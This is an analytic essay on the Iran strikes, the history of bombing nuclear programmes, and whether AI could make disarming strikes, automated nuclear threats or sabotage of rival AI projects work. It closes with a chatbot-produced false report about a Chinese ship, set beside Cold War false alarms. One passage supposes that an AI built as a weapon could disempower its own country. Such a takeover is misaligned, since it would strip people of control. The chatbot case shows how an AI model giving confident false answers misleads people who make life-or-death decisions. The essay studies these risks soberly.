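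Reported death tolls differ. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175, and a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults. But Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives 168 as the minimum for all deaths, so someone may have confused the total with the number of children. Bloomberg reported that 123 children were killed.

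The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Pentagon investigators sent their findings to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, in April, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. An unnamed official told Egypt Independent that the inquiry was delayed because it had to examine failures that went back years. But an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

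### The best case for each side

Supporters of the strikes argue that the deal's limits were due to expire, so even if everyone had kept to it, Iran could have built a large enrichment industry after 2031 and stayed permanently within weeks of a bomb, with sanctions lifted. They add that Iran had lied to inspectors before, and that by June 2025 four years of talks had failed while the stockpile grew. The bombing removed Iran's known enrichment plants. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. If Iran does try, the United States and Israel can bomb again, since they have shown they can reach the sites.

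The known plants have been out of action for about seventeen months, which is substantial given that Iran might otherwise have been a week from having enough material for a bomb. The deal's main limits held for longer, about three and a half years, from January 2016 to mid-2019.

Critics answer that the bombing removed the plants but left the most dangerous material unaccounted for, and ended the inspections that would have shown what Iran was doing with that material. Iran now has a stronger motive to build a bomb, because the United States attacked it twice during negotiations but has not attacked North Korea since it tested one. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its leader. Khamenei had also declared nuclear weapons forbidden by Islam. People disagree about how much that ruling restrained Iran, but he can no longer enforce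 it.

The argument about motive is plausible but hard to prove. Iranian officials were talking about a change of nuclear doctrine in 2024, before the strikes. Some of Iran's leaders may have drawn the opposite lesson, that enriching to 60 per cent led to air strikes and gained them nothing. Inspectors could have helped to show which view was prevailing.

The decisions of 2018 and 2025 are best judged separately. Leaving the deal in 2018 looks like a mistake even to someone who distrusts Iran. Trump could have kept it and tried to extend it while most of its important limits stayed in force for another thirteen years. He gave up those limits because they would expire, and Iran exceeded them a year later. The sanctions cut Iran's oil income but didn't produce the stricter agreement he wanted.

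By June 2025 a deal was a much worse alternative to air strikes than it had once been. Any new agreement would have had to address enough nuclear material for ten bombs and a government that had learned not to rely on American promises. Waiting for the sixth round of talks would have carried little risk, since there was no evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but nobody knows whether the talks would have succeeded.

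The deal's collapse also counts against cooperation. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate never approved, so one president could make it and the next could abandon it. An agreement may not last if it bitterly divides politicians in one of the member countries, however good its inspections are.

### Earlier strikes and coercive bombing

Israel had bombed nuclear reactors twice before. In June 1981 it destroyed the French-built Osirak, near Baghdad, before the reactor started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer examined Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb before the raid but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started one in secret and switched from the reactor to enriching uranium. Her findings count against the claim, which many people still make, that Osirak proves a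 single raid can end a nuclear programme.

That route was harder and slower, so the raid did delay Iraq technically. But by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb, and foreign intelligence had missed much of the effort. Inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War found and dismantled far more of the programme than the wartime bombing had destroyed. Iraq had to accept them because it had lost the war, so the dismantling depended on both force and inspection.

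The second raid, on a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, is a better example for supporters of force. American intelligence believed that North Korea had helped to build the reactor. Syria denied that it was one and, as far as is known, never tried to replace it. Israel stayed silent about the attack for years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Islamic State later held the area for several years, so the raid may have prevented a worse problem than anyone expected, the group's capture of a reactor.

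An air strike can delay a nuclear programme by destroying something the country can't easily replace. Syria had one large building and depended on a foreign supplier. Iran makes its own centrifuges and has thousands of trained people, so its plants are easier to replace than a foreign-built reactor was for Syria or Iraq. It also stores its uranium enriched to 60 per cent in cylinders that a few lorries could carry.

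Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked beyond these famous cases in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They found that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they and its owner have recently fought or have very different foreign policy interests. This creates a selection problem like the one in arms control. If states mostly bomb their bitterest enemies, a bombed country may later pursue a weapon because of the existing hostility rather than the bombing. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and found some evidence that the attacks delayed nuclear programmes, but they doubted that future attackers could count on the same result.

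Trump also used the 2026 campaign to try to coerce Iran into handing over its uranium. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of strategic air campaigns since the First World War, found that bombing rarely makes a government give in by hurting its population or killing its leaders. Bombing works better when it convinces the government that its military strategy can't succeed. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter reached a similar result with statistical tests in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001).

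By this standard, the bombing of Iran was unlikely to get the uranium. It killed the supreme leader and destroyed a lot of conventional equipment, but it didn't make the uranium useless. If the uranium survived underground, it is worth more to Iran now that the country has lost its air defences, both as the start of a deterrent and as something to bargain with.

Supporters of air power can answer with Kosovo, where Serbia gave in after 78 days of NATO bombing in 1999. Historians disagree about how much the bombing contributed, since Russia had stopped backing Serbia and NATO was discussing a ground invasion. Serbia's compliance was also easier to verify, because NATO could see its troops leaving. If Iran gave in over its uranium, inspectors would still have to find and weigh it.

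## Whether AI could make superior force pay

Iran's most dangerous uranium may have survived the bombing because nobody outside the country knew exactly where it was. Nuclear powers have long relied on similar concealment to protect their weapons. If AI could reliably find hidden weapons, a state that prepared to destroy them might be safer than one that negotiated, and much of the historical evidence for restraint would be out of date.

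AI might make superior force more effective in two other ways. A government could make its nuclear threats more believable by letting a machine decide whether to carry them out, or it could stop a dangerous rival by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects.

### How good a disarming strike would have to be

Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each of a country's 100 mobile missile launchers. If that chance is 90 per cent, ten launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.003 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 per cent. The attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent per launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all.

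These percentages cover both finding and destroying the launchers. An attacker that locates only 95 per cent of the launchers can destroy at most 95 per cent of them, however accurate its missiles are, so better detection could matter a great deal.

Missile defence would make the attacker's job easier. Suppose a strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, every surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. The chance that a given launcher gets a warhead through is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, the same as if the attacker had no missile defence but a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. Supporters of military superiority can therefore hope for a useful result even if both systems are far from perfect.

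The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal. Suppose the attacker's software normally allows a 99 per cent success rate, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has fooled it and the rate drops to 50 per cent. The average is then 94 per cent. The attacker's chance of destroying every launcher would be only 0.2 per cent if errors were independent at that average rate, but it is 33 per cent with a shared error, because most of the failures happen together. The shared error also creates a one-in-ten chance that about fifty launchers survive.

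AI makes shared errors more likely, since the same model might interpret the images of every launcher. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole strike against a real enemy, so it would partly be guessing how likely it is to be fooled. The defender is vulnerable to shared failures too, because one weakness in its radios or camouflage could expose many launchers at once.

Small submarine forces, by contrast, have too few submarines to compensate if each became much easier to find. Britain and France each try to keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. If only one is out, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of sinking it has a 90 per cent chance of removing everything at sea. With four at sea, the same odds against each still give a 66 per cent chance of sinking them all. But one survivor can carry dozens of warheads, so a failed attack would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

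### Finding and hiding

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear arsenals were becoming more vulnerable, because accurate weapons had made hardened silos less protective and better sensors and data processing were making forces harder to hide. By their estimate, the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo rose from 9 per cent in 1985 to 80 per cent in 2017. They also questioned further arms cuts, since a smaller force gives an attacker fewer targets.

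AI could add to this trend. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes drones that watch mobile launchers continuously while software combines their pictures with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol. Software could also plan searches and follow a submarine once it has been found. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train such systems to track submarines better than people can.

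Speed matters because launchers move. In half an hour, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile, a launcher travelling at 60 km an hour can move up to 30 km from its last known position, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the attacker learns the launcher's new position five minutes before impact, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres. Faster software helps only if the attacker can also redirect the weapon in flight or already has aircraft nearby.

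There is no public evidence that any country can carry out a disarming strike on a major nuclear power. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a single confirmed kill. In June 2025, the Israeli military said it had destroyed roughly half of Iran's launchers in twelve days. If the claim is right, that is a huge improvement, but Israel needed control of the air and far more time than a disarming strike would allow. Russia and China would be much harder to fly over. According to the *Texas National Security Review* article, researchers lack the evidence to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically.

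Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that better sensors will be decisive, arguing in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI also helps the side that hides and deceives. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, develops this argument with examples from Ukraine, where both armies use decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. AI could add false images to a satellite feed or send misleading data to an automated detection system. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine and adjust it as they go.

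If a country hides its 100 launchers among 400 decoys and an attacker can't tell which are real, the attacker has 500 targets. Aiming two warheads at each would take 1,000, about two-thirds of the deployed warheads that New START allowed. The attacker can save warheads by ignoring the less convincing targets, but it then risks sparing a real launcher disguised as a decoy.

Lieber and Press seem more persuasive about silos, which can't move, and Geist about submarines, which have a whole ocean to hide in. Mobile launchers are somewhere in between. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if the attacker had AI far more capable than people. It also cites others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

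The Cold War shows that a lead in detection can last for years. The US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines by their noise. The Soviet navy learned how exposed its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American sailor who sold secrets to the Soviets from the late 1960s until 1985. It built quieter submarines and kept more of them in protected waters near home. Even with its lead, the United States never came close to being able to track every Soviet weapon on land and at sea at once.

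Even a partial lead might give a state some bargaining power, if Kroenig is right that states with superior nuclear forces tend to do better in nuclear crises. But the state would have to reveal its lead to frighten a rival, and that would show the rival what to fix.

### What the weaker side would do

The simplest response for the weaker side is to build more weapons. If the attacker's success rate is 99 per cent per launcher, doubling the force from 100 to 200 cuts the chance that none survives from 37 to 13 per cent. To restore its original odds, the attacker would have to halve its failure rate, raising its success rate to 99.5 per cent. McNamara's objection to damage limitation applies here, because the result depends on which side can improve more cheaply. China expects to face better American sensors and missile defences. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*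 that it is on course to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Its leaders haven't said how far fear of a disarming strike explains the buildup.

Building more weapons takes years, however, while a frightened government can change its launch procedures much sooner. It could prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, or authorise local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both changes make a disarming strike less likely to succeed and an accidental war more likely. The *Texas National Security Review* article therefore predicts that governments confident they can retaliate will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire.

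Geist's uncertain world isn't necessarily safe either. The Modern War Institute expects doubt about the nuclear balance to encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, though the same doubt could discourage an attacker who can't be sure of finding every target. New technology can also make people overconfident. The *Texas National Security Review* article describes a common early period of hype in which people think a system works better than it does. A president who believed a 99.9 per cent figure during that period might discover the mistake only after the strike.

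If AI made a disarming strike reliable, it would seriously weaken the case for cooperation, because a state disarmed in one strike couldn't punish the cheater afterward. The evidence so far doesn't support the prediction that AI will do this, but it does support a more modest worry that fear of such a strike will make agreement both more useful and harder to reach.

Deep cuts would become riskier. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, reducing a force from 100 launchers to 50 would raise the chance that none survives from 37 to 61 per cent. Inspections would also become riskier, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give, because better software could make each location an inspector records more useful militarily. Some limits might still be practical. Two governments could promise to keep their ships and sensors out of each other's submarine patrol areas, and each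 could look for intruders. But neither could check a promise not to run better software on existing satellite images.

### Perimeter and the automated threat

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union took delegation further than most governments with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. In most accounts, rockets would then have broadcast the launch order to Soviet forces.

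Perimeter was only partly automatic, because people had to activate it and, in these accounts, other people still had to launch. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The Modern War Institute repeats reports that Russia still has it. The institute also quotes a 2022 North Korean statement that if an attack endangered the command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence specialists, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand.

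A reasonable argument for such a system is that a leader who knows retaliation will happen even after his own death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which suggests that it wanted this reassurance at least as much as it wanted to frighten anyone.

A government could also announce such a system to get something it wants. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate looks like a bluff because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out anyway unless someone programmed it to take that into account. Handing over the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, to use Thomas Schelling's comparison. The other driver has to swerve if he believes the wheel is gone.

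### Three surveys about Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people would believe such a threat. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

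In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group also read that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it.

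The first survey told participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the second survey because it might have exaggerated the effect. Each participant in these two surveys saw one version of the threat, but the third group, British MPs, was so small that each member saw both, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
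|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent under both versions.

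The MPs' answers are odd, because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The survey didn't test either explanation. The shorter account in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* leaves out this complication and presents automated threats as both more credible and more effective, though only the first survey clearly found both.

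The experiments are useful because nobody has data on real automated threats. They also have limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. The participants were not responsible for anyone's life, and no adviser offered them a third choice, such as attacking the launch system's communications. The MPs saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to know. All the participants were British, and the threat came from a leader many of them already feared.

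The biggest limitation is that participants learned from a trusted source that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to prove it. Showing the system to the other side's spies might reveal how to disable it, and leaving a way to switch it off would let the other side wait for the leader to do so. The surveys also measured only the target's reaction, not whether a leader would want to give up control. The *Texas National Security Review* article points out that leaders usually try hard to keep their options open.

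The leader would also have to accept a new risk of accidental war. If the system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of launching by mistake, a thirty-day crisis would carry a 3 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear attack. Both sides could copy the tactic, and then neither driver would have a steering wheel. (Warning systems do make mistakes, as Soviet officers found in 1983, when theirs reported American missiles that didn't exist.)

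The surveys weaken the case for cooperation a little, because they suggest that a reckless state could gain from giving up human control. They also show why its rivals would want an agreement to prevent this. An automated system used for coercion should be fairly easy to detect, because a government has to announce it for the threat to work. A secret system like Perimeter would be much harder to verify, because it could be a few lines of software in a bunker. An agreement might therefore do more to discourage states from making automated threats than to stop them from automating retaliation.

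### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The third argument concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is better than people in nearly every field. If only one country had it, that country might invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might get around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It would then win outright, which is not a possible outcome in either of the two games at the start.

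In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a leading rival's project before that could happen. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

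Sabotage could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with missiles fired at data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making these steps clear in advance so that a rival can read them as warnings. It also recommends that governments build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways of checking what rivals are doing.

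Despite its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to the bombing of Iran than to nuclear deterrence, a comparison Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, while MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. They say it therefore doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, though being unable to identify an attacker would seriously weaken a threat to retaliate.

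### Can a rival see what it needs to stop?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress in AI is hard to observe. Satellites can see data centres, and trade records may reveal purchases of advanced chips, but a better algorithm could matter just as much and can't be seen from space. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had apparently developed much more cheaply than its American competitors. Progress may also come in sudden jumps and at many sites, and a spy sent to check on a rival can also steal its methods.

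When an event is rare, most warnings of it can be false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would detect this 90 per cent of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Fewer than one in six of their alarms would be right. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary project, but if it waited for better evidence it might act too late. Each side would also know that the other faced this choice, and might be tempted to strike first.

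Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence would have this problem, whether or not anyone adopted their proposals. They expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave enough time to notice and act. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that their proposals don't create the fear, but a prepared capacity for sabotage gives a frightened government a way to act on a false alarm, so it could make the problem worse.

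### Where the line is, and what follows

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is fairly easy to recognise. The corresponding line for AI is harder to draw. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that worries about losing control of advanced AI, objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja do name one red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. But AI already does much of the programming at AI companies, and people could withdraw from the work gradually, so it isn't obvious when a foreign government should send the first warning.

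They answer that deterrence often works even when the lines are vague. They say that people exploit the unusual precision of tax law, while a vague word such as "reasonable" works well enough elsewhere in law. They also note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly how it would respond. The grid example is weak, since potential attackers may have had other reasons not to attack. A country that shuts down a power grid also knows that it has done so, whereas an AI company might cross a vague line without realising it.

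The most difficult objection concerns escalation. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that even a credible threat might not deter, because halting a project costs a state about as much as having it destroyed. To put this in numbers, let G be what a state would gain from succeeding, s the chance that a rival sabotages the project first, and L what the state would lose from sabotage *beyond* the project itself. Racing is worthwhile when

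(1 − s)G > sL, which means s < G/(G + L).

If L is zero, any chance that the project will succeed makes racing worthwhile. If G is 100 and L is 10, the rival must have at least a 91 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter racing. If L is also 100, a 50 per cent chance is enough. A threat to destroy only the project is therefore relatively safe to make, but it works only if the rival is nearly certain to succeed. A more severe threat can work with less certainty, but it brings the two countries closer to war.

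Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that the threat would always stop a determined state. They argue that such a state would still have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might choose a less dangerous way of developing AI. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions and could justify stronger action. This is a reasonable defence of gradual warnings, but the stronger action might be a missile strike on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of stopping or copying its rivals.

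Their comparison with Iran has also become less encouraging since they wrote in September 2025, because a long loss of inspections and a second war followed the strikes. An AI project could be harder to contain because its researchers could keep copies of their models and methods elsewhere. Destroying the data centre would probably still delay the project, as the bombing delayed Iran's, because advanced chips are expensive and slow to replace. But it would probably also leave the attacker knowing less about what the surviving researchers were doing.

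### Racing, restraint and inspected data centres

Unlike maximal lethality, MAIM requires each side to leave its projects open to attack. In the ABM Treaty, both superpowers similarly agreed not to defend their cities. A government that believed in winning whatever the consequences would instead protect its data centres while it raced ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even the likely winner should not want a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They doubt that the first country to build it could dominate the others, and they think that racing makes war and loss of control over AI more likely. Losing control would be a new way for superior force to fail, because the AI that a country built as a weapon might disempower that country.

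Even a small risk of catastrophe can make racing worse than mutual restraint. Suppose two equal countries each get 3 if neither races. If both race, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets nothing, but with probability r the race ends in a catastrophe worth −100 to both. Racing is then worth 5(1 − r) − 100r to each on average, which is more than 3 only if r is below about 2 per cent.

The answer changes if the rival will race whatever happens and would create the same risk of catastrophe by racing alone. Holding back then makes no one safer and gives up the chance of winning. A supporter of American superiority who believes this about China has a coherent reason to race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that an American attempt to win could provoke it into doing so.

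Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to cooperation, because governments would rather have inspections than live with constant sabotage. They suggest devices that confirm where advanced chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Large data centres use so much electricity and give off so much heat that they may be almost as easy to count as missile silos. Finding out what the chips inside are doing is harder, much as satellites could count missiles but not the warheads on them. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was training a dangerous new system or serving ordinary customers, without learning enough to copy the owner's work.

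## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

A government that relies on superior force has to know what it is attacking, and AI can quickly produce wrong answers. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst, relying on a chatbot, had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the boarding.

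CNN first reported the episode on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relies on unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated the story without adding their own sources, so their coverage doesn't make it more reliable.

### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst worked for a special operations command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* reports, citing CNN, that the analyst asked a chatbot about the material. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Schuler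 (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence.

Some parts of the story have more support than others. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which follows CNN's wording closely, attributes the plan to intercept the ship to four people. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two, and one other person, said that military aircraft were already in the air. A single source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". (The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives these two remarks to different people, which is probably a slip.)

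CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The two may differ little; a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN didn't give the ship's destination. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that no one outside the military knows what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst doubted it. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN's questions.

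The missing cargo makes the error hard to classify. Several outlets call it a *hallucination*, meaning something false that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact. But vacuum pumps, strong aluminium tubes and carbon fibre all have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the chatbot may have misread a real item on the list. CIA analysts made the same kind of mistake in 2002, when they concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The tubes were for artillery rockets, and the US government used the false claim to justify invading Iraq.

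How close the two countries came to war is also uncertain. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but calls the aborted operation "merely a misuse of resources". The 2001 collision killed a Chinese pilot but did not lead to war. However, boarding parties sometimes meet resistance, and this one would have arrived during a war.

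Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both this episode and the Minab school strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats later cited the ship incident in a letter mostly about President Trump's own use of chatbots and requested a briefing by 11 November.

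### Three Cold War false alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, warning screens in the United States showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live computer system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Missile crews went on alert. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

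On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more, then none, and then missiles from land. The Pentagon's screens showed something different, and NORAD's staff said they had no sign of an attack. Bomber crews had already started their engines. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused the alert by putting wrong numbers into routine test messages. The same fault caused another alert three days later.

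Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounts one of these alarms in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the night about 220 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. He was about to wake Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Historians have trouble matching the story to a particular date, so it is weaker evidence than the military's own records.

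Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not detected anything. But the radars couldn't have detected the missiles yet, so this was weak evidence. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. Investigators found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

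Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and some specialists, including Pavel Podvig, doubt that Soviet leaders would have fired because of a satellite warning alone. But if he had reported the warning as a real attack, his report would have reached a nervous leadership three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

| | What failed | What contradicted the alarm | Time |
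|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Training data appeared as a real attack | Satellites and radars | About 6 minutes until the alert ended |
| NORAD, 1980 | A chip corrupted messages | Inconsistent screens, and no sign of attack at NORAD | Minutes |
| Petrov, 1983 | Satellites misread sunlight | The small number of missiles, later the radars | A few minutes to decide, about 15 for the radars |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified cargo | The underlying intelligence | Unknown, probably hours or days |

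A cargo ship moving at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so the officials in 2026 probably had much more time than Petrov. They still made the decisive check last. In 1979 and 1980, staff had other instruments and a routine for consulting them. In 2026, the people preparing the operation had a finished document, and they apparently didn't know that someone had used a chatbot to produce it.

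The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot. In 1980, the numbers on the screens jumped about in a way they would not have in a real attack. The 1979 exercise data was harder to recognise as false because it simulated a Soviet attack. A chatbot's mistake is more like the 1979 case because it comes in fluent sentences with a plausible explanation.

### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

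Suppose each time a warning system checks for an attack, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one is under way. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks made when there is no attack.

A million checks will include about 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99. The other 999,900 checks produce about 1,000 false alarms. So only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real, although the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

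The actual chance of a nuclear attack at any given moment is much lower than 1 in 10,000, so an even larger share of actual alarms would be false. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated NORAD's errors in 1980, counted about 150 false alarms over eighteen months that were serious enough to need evaluation, and there were no attacks in that time.

Detecting every attack instead of 99 per cent of them would leave the chance that a reported attack is real at 9 per cent. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 checks would raise it to about 50 per cent. If a second sensor that is equally good and fails independently also reports an attack, the chance rises from 9 to 99 per cent. If the second sensor reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000.

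The second sensor has to be a separate source of evidence. Having AI rewrite the chatbot's answer in official format added no evidence, but it probably made readers more confident. Signals intelligence and public information might have counted as two sources if the analyst had examined them separately, but the chatbot had already merged them into one conclusion.

The calculation also shows why a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. If the chance of an attack is really 1 in 100, the same alarm is right 91 per cent of the time, so people are correct to take it more seriously. But if tension makes them think the chance is 1 in 100 when it is 1 in 10,000, they will treat a 9 per cent chance of attack as a 91 per cent chance. A claim about nuclear cargo must have seemed quite believable during a war over Iran's nuclear programme.

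Faster analysis can also produce more false alarms. If an analyst with a chatbot can check 1,000 manifests in the time it used to take to check ten, and the error rate stays the same, there will be a hundred times as many. The analyst may also find real smuggling that nobody would have had time to look for. Whether the faster analysis is worthwhile depends on whether anyone has time to check the alarms.

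### Automation bias

People tend to give a machine's advice too much weight and check it too little, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, demonstrated it in an experiment with students on a simulated flight task. Students who monitored the instruments without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the important events. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice although accurate instruments contradicted it.

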